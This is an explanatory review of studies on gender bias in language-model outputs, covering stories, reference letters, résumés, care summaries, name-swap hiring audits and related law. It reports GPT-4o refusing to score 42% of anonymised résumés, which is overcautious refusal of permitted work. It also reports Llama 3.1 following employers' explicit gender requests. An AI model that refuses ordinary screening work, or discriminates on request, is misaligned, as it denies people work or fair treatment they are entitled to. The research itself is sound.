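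Other studies have found effects on attitudes and interests. *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls' and Women's Gender Stereotypes* (2018) reviews experiments with books and advertisements and reports that girls mostly held weaker stereotypes after seeing women in unusual roles, though a few studies found otherwise. According to *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (2013), such books have led children to play more with toys associated with the other gender and change their career goals. A meta-analysis of stereotypes in mass media, cited in *Gender Stereotypes in a Children's Television Program* (2018), found an average negative effect of 0.38 standard deviations on members of the stereotyped group and a positive effect of 0.17 on others.

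### Stories written by AI

A search found no experiment that tested whether AI-written stories change their readers' beliefs about gender. Research on human-written stories is relevant, since a child may not know or care who wrote a story. But the stories in Block's experiment were almost entirely about which gender likes maths, whereas the bedtime stories that models write for daughters and for sons differ by about half a word of each kind. One of these bedtime stories probably has a far smaller effect, and nobody has measured the effect of hundreds of them over several years.

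It isn't even clear whether the long-term effect would be to strengthen stereotypes or weaken them. Stories about boys who love maths might strengthen them, as might animal stories with hardly any females, but the many female doctors and scientists in chat models' stories might weaken them. Researchers could measure the effect on beliefs by randomly assigning families who already use a story generator to the ordinary version or a more balanced one, then testing the children months later.

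## Generated documents that inform decisions: résumés and care summaries

Language models also write about real people, in reference letters, résumés and summaries of care records. Someone then reads the document and decides whether to offer the person a job or a carer. The model can affect that decision without recommending anything. If it leaves out an illness, or describes a manager as pleasant instead of effective, the reader may decide differently about the same person.

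*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record meetings about a person's care needs, transcribe them and summarise them in a standard template. After the assessment, the council decides whether the person qualifies for social care. An official who wasn't at the meeting may have little information besides the summary, so a mild description of someone's needs can lead the council to offer less care.

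### Reference letters

In an early study of such documents, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write one reference letter for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student, and another for Joseph, a male student of the same age. ChatGPT praised Kelly's teamwork and called her a "well-liked member" of the academic community, while it called Joseph a "natural leader" and a "role model". In 120 letters based only on a name, gender, age and occupation, the odds that a word expressed agency were 18% higher in letters about men than in letters about women, and the odds that it expressed communion were 9% lower.

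In the main test, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, biographies from Wikipedia, each in a male and a female version. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca produced 4,228. A classifier labelled sentences in the letters as agentic or communal, and both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men. Assuming half the letters were about women, the gaps were small, at about 0.27 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca. The test statistics were large (10.47 and 8.42) partly because such statistics grow with the number of letters.

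Wan and colleagues also conclude that the models amplify bias when they make things up. They picked out the sentences that the biography didn't support and found that, for women, these were less agentic than the full letters. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were more agentic than the full letters, and got a p-value of 1.00. In a one-sided test, a value that high means the difference runs the other way, so the men's invented sentences were less agentic too. On all three qualities measured (agency, formality and positivity), both models' invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for women and men, so the results don't show that invention widens the gap between the genders. The shared direction may simply reflect that models writing reference letters often invent remarks about what someone is like to work with.

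A more recent paper, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, examined letters for applicants to train as orthopaedic surgeons and found no significant gender difference in length or in broad measures of language. The letters did differ in some narrower kinds of words, including personal pronouns and words about helping others, but it is unclear whether the people who read applications would notice. However, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias detected it. The bias may be widespread, or, as Pikuliak suspects, studies that find no bias may be less likely to be published.

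### Younger women with less experience

A model can get the dates and facts in a résumé wrong in a gendered way, so the problem isn't limited to documents that are mostly opinion, such as reference letters. In June 2024, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write résumés for imaginary applicants and compared the ages it gave to women and men (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, 2025).

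The researchers took 16 female and 16 male names from an earlier hiring audit. Each set had four Hispanic, four Asian, four Black and four white names, and the audit had matched the two sets for popularity, familiarity and the age people associate with them. The researchers told ChatGPT that the named person was applying for a certain job in the United States and asked for a résumé with a date of birth, a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills. ChatGPT wrote 20 résumés for each combination of the 32 names and 54 jobs, for a total of 34,560.

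On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Another 2,700 résumés, for which the prompt gave neither name nor gender, fell between the two groups. In a third set, ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself, and the men were again older, by 1.3 years. This set doesn't depend on the 32 names, and it avoids an oddity in the main analysis, where the researchers say they controlled for the applicant's name. Each name has only one gender, so fully controlling for names would leave no gender difference to measure.

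The age gap doesn't come from the labour market, since American census data show no clear difference in age between working women and men. But the researchers found a similar gap online, where women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos, especially in well-paid and prestigious jobs. Text has the same pattern. In the word vectors of GPT-2 Large, roles that were closer to men were also closer to old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles such as "intern" and "chairman of the board". A model trained on such text could easily learn to portray women as younger, though Guilbeault says in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) that the exact source is hard to identify.

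The gap in experience is harder to judge. The researchers had census figures for age but no comparable benchmark for experience, and real women may have somewhat less experience than men at a given age because they more often take time off to raise children.

Real applicants also don't ask ChatGPT to make up their date of birth, and they normally supply a work history, so the model has much less to make up. The study shows which details the model makes up for women when given only a name, which could matter when an applicant leaves gaps for it to fill. These details may also do representational harm. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist whose team compiled the names, told Science News (*Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*) that it is harmful for women to see themselves portrayed as if their story tailed off in their 30s or 40s.

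### How ChatGPT rated the résumés

The researchers then gave the résumés back to ChatGPT, along with the job title, and asked it to score each one from 1 to 100 for quality and fit. Older applicants scored higher, by about 0.04 points for each extra year of age after accounting for the job and the name. The gain per year was a further 0.04 points larger for men than for women. Older men received the highest scores, while young men scored below young women.

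These effects are very small. At 0.04 points a year, being 1.6 years younger lowers a woman's score by about 0.06 points out of 100. The difference between the slopes adds up to more over a career, with a man gaining 1.2 points more than a woman from age 30 to 60. That might still change who gets an interview, because the average scores for all ages were between about 94 and 98, and an employer ranking applicants by score would sometimes have to choose between near ties.

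The published result concerns how ChatGPT's scores rise with age, and it includes a disadvantage for young men. It is narrower than the Science News account, which said ChatGPT rated the women as less qualified than the men. It is also unclear how much of the older men's advantage comes from the rating, because ChatGPT was scoring different résumés that it had written itself. It may favour older men, or it may have written them better résumés and then scored those fairly. Separating the two would require changing only the name on a finished résumé, as hiring audits do.

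Stanford University's article suggests that employers' screening tools may put older women at a disadvantage. The ratings give some reason to check for this, but a real 55-year-old woman would submit her own employment history, and a screening tool can't change her age or experience.

### The same care notes for a man and a woman

Summaries of existing records are closer to how organisations use language models. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) asked whether a model would summarise the same care notes differently if they were about a man instead of a woman. The study used real notes from a London council, in which social workers described the needs of older people between 2010 and 2020.

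Rickman started with the records of 3,046 people and removed near-duplicates and notes that were too short, or too long for his computer to process. He also removed notes about domestic violence and notes that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's model Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and wrote a second version of each text with the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. This left 617 pairs, about people with an average age of 82.

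Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's press statement, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives the number of pairs as 29,616.) Two of the models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019. The other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, came out in 2024, and Rickman used small versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

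Gemma's summaries differed most between women and men, while Llama 3's showed no significant difference on any consistent measure. The table shows how often the two newer models used words related to three themes. The original notes contained these words equally often for both genders.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
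| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so Gemma used about one more word on physical health for men than for women in every five or six summaries. Some individual words differed more. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times and 105 times, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. "Despite" was more common for women, as in statements that a woman coped despite her limitations.

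The largest difference was in the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma often began a woman's summary by saying that the text described her needs, whereas it began a man's by saying what he needed. In a short summary, an opening that only announces the topic leaves less room to describe the illness. Rickman didn't test whether this explains why women's summaries mentioned fewer health problems.

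He checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men. He searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes and found only 18 cases across the four models, 11 of them about women. The differences therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

The older models differed less consistently. BART used "disabled" 18 times for women and never for men, almost the reverse of Gemma. In one pair of summaries, it said the woman was making "unwise decisions" about her care but left this out for the man. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also found that biases in newer models were stable but varied between models. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Over half of English councils use language models to support social workers, but LSE notes that it is unclear which models they use.

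Llama 3 may have done well because it had also prepared the texts and could summarise its own wording more consistently. Rickman repeated the test with about 400 invented case notes, written by language models, and again found differences for Gemma but none for Llama 3. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the original set of notes, though the repeat test doesn't fully settle the matter.

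### Whether milder wording means less care

A positive description helps the applicant in a reference letter, but it can hurt the person described in a care summary, because councils give care to people who can't manage without it. Two automatic tools, including the regard classifier that Sheng and colleagues had built for GPT-2, rated Gemma's summaries as slightly more positive for women. A developer looking for insults would have concluded that Gemma favoured women. GPT-3's stories made women less powerful than men. Training a model to describe women as capable and resilient, in order to correct this, could make it worse at describing women who need help if it learned the correction too broadly.

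The law also affects whether a difference in wording matters. Under *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, an adult in England qualifies if an illness or impairment leaves them unable to achieve at least two of ten outcomes, and if this significantly affects their well-being or is likely to. The outcomes include eating properly, keeping clean and using local services. A person counts as unable to do something if they can do it only with help, in significant pain, at a risk to someone's health or safety, or much more slowly than normal.

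By this standard, some of Gemma's differences should have no effect, while others concern exactly what the council has to decide.

| Summary for a man | Summary of the same notes for a woman | Relevance to eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| "unable to meet his needs at home" | "requires assistance with daily living activities" | Little, since needing help counts as being unable |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" | Indirect, since the illness explains the need |
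| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" | Direct, since using local services is one of the ten outcomes |
| "no care package and poor mobility" | "independent and able to maintain her personal care" | Direct, since keeping clean is one of the ten outcomes |

An assessor who knows the rules should treat "unable" and "requires assistance" alike, so part of the gap Rickman counted is probably harmless. But describing a woman as independent gives an assessor a reason to refuse her care, or at least to see her later. Rickman also expects descriptions of greater need to lead to faster help.

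He chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common such contrasts are. Two summaries of the same man's notes would also differ by chance, and some pairs presumably made the woman seem more in need. The totals are a better guide to how often the wording differed. Gemma used "unable" 97 more times for men across 3,702 pairs, or about one extra use for every 38 pairs. The difference in that word would not disadvantage most women, though it might seriously disadvantage a few.

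### What an outcome study would need to record

Rickman measured summaries, and Guilbeault and colleagues measured a model's ratings of fictional applicants. Neither study followed a document to a decision about a real person. The documents would lead to unequal allocation only if a decision-maker read them, took their wording at face value and acted on it without learning the facts some other way. Rickman accepts that meeting the person should correct some first impressions, but thinks it optimistic to expect a meeting to correct them all.

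Other research supports parts of this chain. Spiro (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four public issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, compared with people who saw none. But these summaries took a clear position, which is a much stronger influence than one extra health word in every five care summaries, and the readers were not professionals with a file to consult.

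For job applications, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Wan and colleagues cite research in which readers considered agentic language more hirable than communal language, but *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites a study in which women whose cover letters used less feminine language were less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields. If employers penalise women for sounding like men, women and men with identical letters would still have unequal chances of being hired.

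Councils are not collecting the missing evidence either. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils. The study found that evaluations of AI transcription tools focus more on efficiency than on effects on people. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Those who trust a tool most are presumably the least likely to notice when it leaves something out.

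An experiment could test the effect on readers without putting anyone's care at risk. Social workers would read summaries of past cases and decide who qualifies for care and for how many hours. Half of the summaries would use the wording that the model produced for a man, and half the wording it produced for a woman. Within each group, the researchers would present half of the people as men and half as women. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a lower offer came from the milder wording or from the social worker's own ideas about women. They would also need several summaries of the same notes with the gender unchanged, to see how much decisions vary by chance. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests models' decisions on gender-swapped emergency cases, includes a similar check for random variation and a version of each case without name or gender.

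A council could find out what happens in practice by randomly assigning cases to summaries written by different models or by people. It would have to keep the full notes, the name and version of the model, the summary, and any changes the social worker made. Someone who hadn't seen the summary would also have to assess each person's needs, because women and men in care may differ in how ill they are or how much help they get at home. The council would then record the decision on eligibility, the hours or money offered, the waiting time, any appeal, and later events such as falls and hospital admissions.

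Such a trial would have to be very large. If half of the women assessed qualify for care and milder summaries reduce this to 49%, researchers would need about 39,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A council that assessed 3,000 women a year would never notice the effect in its own figures, although it would be turning away 30 women each year who should have qualified.

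## Swapping the name on a job application

A reference letter or a care summary affects a decision only through the person who reads it, but some employers now have a language model assess applicants directly. Researchers test these assessments by giving a model the same application twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and comparing the answers. Because the applications are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from the names.

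Economists devised this method, called a paired audit, to test human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Models are easier to audit than people because a recruiter who got the same résumé under two names might notice, while a model processes each request separately.

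### Yes or no to a phone interview

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the study of large companies to language models. They invented four candidates for each of 6,006 adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. They made four versions of each candidate, with the name of a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. Comparing the man and woman of the same race gives two pairs per candidate, or 48,048 in all.

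Thirteen models judged every version separately. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should go on to a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero so each model gave its most likely answer.

In most pairs the man and the woman get the same answer, and these pairs cancel out when one acceptance rate is subtracted from the other. Only the split pairs affect the result:

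gap = (pairs with a yes only for the man − pairs with a yes only for the woman) / all pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the models, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The gap is (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men.

| Model | Accepted only the man | Accepted only the woman | Gap, in points | All applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
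| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men | 91% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,738 | 1,684 | 0.11 for men (not significant) | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | 0.03 for women (not significant) | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 499 | 586 | 0.18 for women | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 819 | 1,016 | 0.41 for women | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 834 | 1,087 | 0.53 for women | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1,200 | 1,502 | 0.63 for women | 49% |
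| GLM-5.1 | 1,208 | 1,531 | 0.67 for women | 65% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,681 | 2,008 | 0.68 for women | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,097 | 3,503 | 0.84 for women | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 for women | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women | 46% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women | 25% |

Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, and the other two showed no detectable gap. Gemma 4's result was the weakest of the ten and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

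Most of the gaps are small. Seven of the ten gaps in favour of women are below one percentage point, which fits Pikuliak's finding that chat models accepted male and female applicants at nearly the same rate. How much a gap matters also depends on how many applicants a model accepts. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants and rejected about 10% of the women and 8% of the men. Claude 3 Haiku was much stricter and accepted about 28% of the women and 22% of the men.

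A small overall gap can also hide inconsistent decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the man and the woman different answers in 6,600 pairs, about one in seven. It favoured men and women nearly equally often in these pairs, so neither gender gained much overall, but many applicants would have gained or lost an interview because of a name.

### One old model and twelve newer ones

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models, from favouring men in 2023 to favouring women or neither since. Only one of the models they tested, GPT-3.5, predates 2024, so the claim about 2023 is based only on that model.

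Other audits found the opposite preference in GPT-3.5. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), it preferred women's names for 23 of 30 occupations. In a 2024 audit called JobFair, Wang and others tested ten models on real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: seven of the ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 was biased against them in all three. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the disagreement suggests that the model's preference for men in Gao's test had as much to do with the test as with the year the model was released.

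The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods matured, brought them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-3.5 favoured men, GPT-4o-mini favoured women and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hire Me or Not?*, had already suggested that such training could introduce new biases opposite to the traditional stereotypes. But Gao's study tested only finished models, which also differ in size and training text. A proper test would run the audit on one model before and after each stage of its training, as Gadhia and colleagues did for OLMo 3's stories.

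Gao and colleagues ran the same audit for race and report further evidence for a common cause: models that favour Black applicants also tend to favour women. The correlation across the 13 models, calculated from their figures, is only about 0.3. It falls to about zero without GPT-3.5, so this evidence depends on the same single model as the reversal.

The test differs from real screening in several ways. The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date of each advert but did not describe the work, so a model could not check a candidate's skills against the requirements. The models answered in one word, so they could not weigh strengths and weaknesses in their answers. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning, which an employer might well leave on.

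The paper doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b accepted 45% of applicants in the gender test but only 13% in the race test, although it describes the same prompt and adverts for both. For most of the models, the two rates are within a few percentage points of each other. Something besides the names probably differed between the tests for GPT-oss-120b, which makes its gender gap less reliable.

### Choosing between two applicants

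In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had language models write 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions for 70 professions. Each of 22 models then read a job description with two CVs, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and chose the better candidate. Rozado presented each pair again with the names swapped, so that any difference in quality between the CVs would cancel out.

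The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 usable decisions, and every model favoured women to a statistically significant degree. Models that reason before they answer favoured women no more or less than the others did, which suggests that switching off reasoning might not have changed the direction of Gao's results.

The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for the first. Since swapping the names put the woman first in half of the comparisons, the two percentages show how order and gender combined. If f is the share of women chosen when the woman came first, and s the share when she came second, then

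(f + s) / 2 = 0.569 and (f + 1 − s) / 2 = 0.635.

The models chose the woman an estimated 70% of the time when she was listed first, but only 43% when she was listed second. A researcher who had always listed the man first would have concluded that these models prefer men.

An earlier audit found that order can have an extreme effect. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 real job adverts from an Indian government website and asked six small open models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The prompt described the two as equally qualified. They then repeated the test with the order of the titles reversed. The last column of the table is the average of the other two.

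| Model | Chose Ms. X, original order | Chose Ms. X, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1% | 100% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 99% | 93% |

Ministral chose by position almost every time, so it looks like the most sexist model in the study in the original order, but its choices are even between men and women over both orders. Only three of the six models favoured men in the original order, and only two did on average, although the paper's abstract reports that most of the models tend to favour men.

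The question is also artificial. The prompt contained no résumés, so the candidates differed only in title, and a model's answer may have been a guess about which gender the employer wanted. A sensible recruiter would decline to choose on that basis, but Llama 3.1 declined in only 6% of cases, and the other models hardly ever did.

Adding a short description of a personality to the prompt also changed the result. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi prompted Llama 3.1 to be very open to new experience, it chose the woman 95% of the time. When prompted to be disagreeable, it refused to choose for 64% of the adverts, often on the grounds that choosing by gender is discriminatory, and picked the woman for only 11% of the rest. All of these results come from one model and one set of adverts.

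### Scores and salaries

The preference for women that Rozado found almost disappeared when the models rated each CV separately on a scale from 1 to 10. Women still scored 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, but the difference wasn't significant for any single model. He argues that direct comparison brings out biases that separate ratings hide. Another possibility is that a model forced to choose between two nearly equal candidates breaks the tie using the name or the order of the CVs. Employers who use a model only to discard weak applications would then see less of this bias than those who use it to pick between finalists.

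But separate ratings don't always remove the gap. Hoffstedde and colleagues had five recent models score 60 résumés for jobs at Japanese companies, entirely in Japanese. They chose Japan partly because women hold only about 11% of management jobs there, so a model that imitated local practice might favour men. Each résumé appeared under 12 women's names and 12 men's names, chosen because their endings clearly signal gender.

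Women scored 0.16 points out of 10 higher on average. This is 0.22 standard deviations, more than twice the difference in Rozado's ratings. GPT-4o (0.38) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34) had the largest gaps, while Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. Claude had converted American résumés to the Japanese format, so they may not resemble what Japanese applicants write. That shouldn't affect the comparison between names, because the women and the men had identical résumés.

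A model can also favour one gender when deciding whom to hire and the other when setting pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real résumés from 24 fields. They asked the models, in separate requests, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what salary to offer. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are old.

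Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they mostly rated women as better qualified. Yet all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less money. The widest gap in any field was Mistral's in consulting, where it offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Mistral's average gap across all fields was under three cents.

The models favoured women in hiring but offered them lower salaries, so an audit of hiring decisions alone would have found only a bias in favour of women. The lower salaries can't be explained by weaker women being hired, because the résumés were identical and the models answered each question without seeing their other answers. Gao and colleagues asked only about interviews, so their study can't show whether newer models still offer women lower salaries.

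### The kind of job and the wording of the advert

An average over many jobs can hide stereotyped choices. In Rozado's comparisons, the models chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. But they tended to choose women more often in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48 between the share of choices that went to women and the share of women in the job in the United States. The models' stories about workers follow a similar pattern.

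Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined occupations most closely in Llama 3.1, the model least affected by the order of the titles. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Across 23 broad groups of occupations, how often it chose the woman had a correlation of 0.84 with how often Indian employers openly asked for women. The correlation fell to 0.68 when groups with more adverts counted for more. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the few adverts that stated a preference.

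The model's choices also varied with the wording of the advert. The woman's chance of being chosen was 7.6 percentage points higher when the advert mentioned career counselling and 5.6 points higher when it mentioned writing. It was 1.6 to 4.5 points lower when the advert mentioned technical or financial skills. Words such as "empathy" were associated with choosing women, and words such as "aggression" with choosing men. Llama 3.1 also tended to choose women for jobs with flexible hours and men for jobs with night shifts or travel. The words in an advert accounted for about half of the variation in the model's choices. Jobs differ in more than their adverts' wording, so this doesn't prove that rewriting an advert would change the outcome. Testing that would require adverts that describe the same job in different words.

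In about 2% of the adverts, the employer explicitly asked for a man or a woman, and Llama 3.1 followed the request roughly nine times out of ten. The model would therefore do little to stop an employer who wants to discriminate, whichever gender it otherwise tends to favour.

Other studies disagree about how much the job matters. Hoffstedde and colleagues found gaps of similar size in favour of women for doctors, nurses, secretaries and finance managers. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that some models made stereotyped choices for some jobs, and suggests that the pattern may vary with the model and the prompt. Some reactions to a name are also not specific to gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that résumé-matching programs could react as strongly to changes unrelated to gender or race as to changes of name.

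### Instructions that failed and names left out

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Gerszberg and colleagues added a line saying the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion and that the model must evaluate all candidates in an unbiased way. In a separate test, they asked the model to give reasons with each answer. Neither instruction reliably reduced bias, although both worked better for salaries than for hiring.

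The fairness instruction often made bias in hiring decisions worse. In one set of tests, the applicants had gender-neutral names followed by "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them". Without the instruction, GPT-3.5's hiring rates for these groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.26). With it, the difference was far too large to be chance (p < 10⁻⁸⁶). The p-values also fell for five of the other six models. Telling a model to value diversity may lead it to prefer women, even when the same sentence includes an instruction to be unbiased.

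Asking the models for reasons also made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The researchers measured bias by how small the p-values were, which indicates how certain a difference is but little about its size. Their conclusion that the remedies are unreliable is sound, but their scores can't show how much bias remained.

Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed the models more directly, telling them in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The average gap shrank from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. They tested only one wording, so a better one may exist, but two quite different instructions have failed in two studies.

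Using a program to replace each name with a neutral marker before the résumé reached the model did work. The women's advantage fell from 0.139 points to 0.004 in the four models that the researchers could compare. This was nearly inevitable, because the women's and men's résumés were identical apart from the name. The test confirms that the program caught every name, but it doesn't show that removing the name from a real résumé hides the applicant's gender. Real résumés may mention a women's college or a netball team, and the standard Japanese form includes a photograph. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages brought bias back into anonymised résumés.

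GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which the marker replaced the name, apparently because the marker triggered its safety training. An employer who replaced names this way without checking for refusals could lose many applications.

Identical résumés also received different scores in 17% of the comparisons, even at a temperature of zero. Scores for identical requests had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the average advantage of a woman's name. A rejected applicant who tries the same résumé under another name and gets a higher score therefore has little evidence that the name made the difference. It takes many repetitions to separate the effect of the name from this noise.

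Hiding applicants' names does not remove the effect of order, so order needs a separate remedy. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. When he gave each label equally often to women and men, neither gender had an advantage. An employer could similarly run every comparison in both orders and have a person judge the pair whenever the model's answer changes. Based on the figures above, Ministral's answer would change for nearly every advert, which would show the employer that the model is useless for this task.

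### What the law requires

The best-known lawsuit over automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which rejected applicants are suing a company that sells recruitment software. In May 2025, the federal court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The case now includes allegations of discrimination against women.

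Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by asking the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse further group claims over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to the court filings. Workday argues that its customers made the decisions and that each sets up the software differently. The class action hearing will take place in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). None of the audits above tested Workday's products, so their finding that chat models often favour women neither supports nor refutes the claims against Workday.

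The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so companies will have to assess and monitor them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's. Of the 13 models in Gao's study, only Claude 3 Haiku would fall below that threshold, because it accepted men at about 79% of the rate for women. Llama 3.1 8B would pass easily, although changing the name changed its answer for one in seven pairs of applicants.
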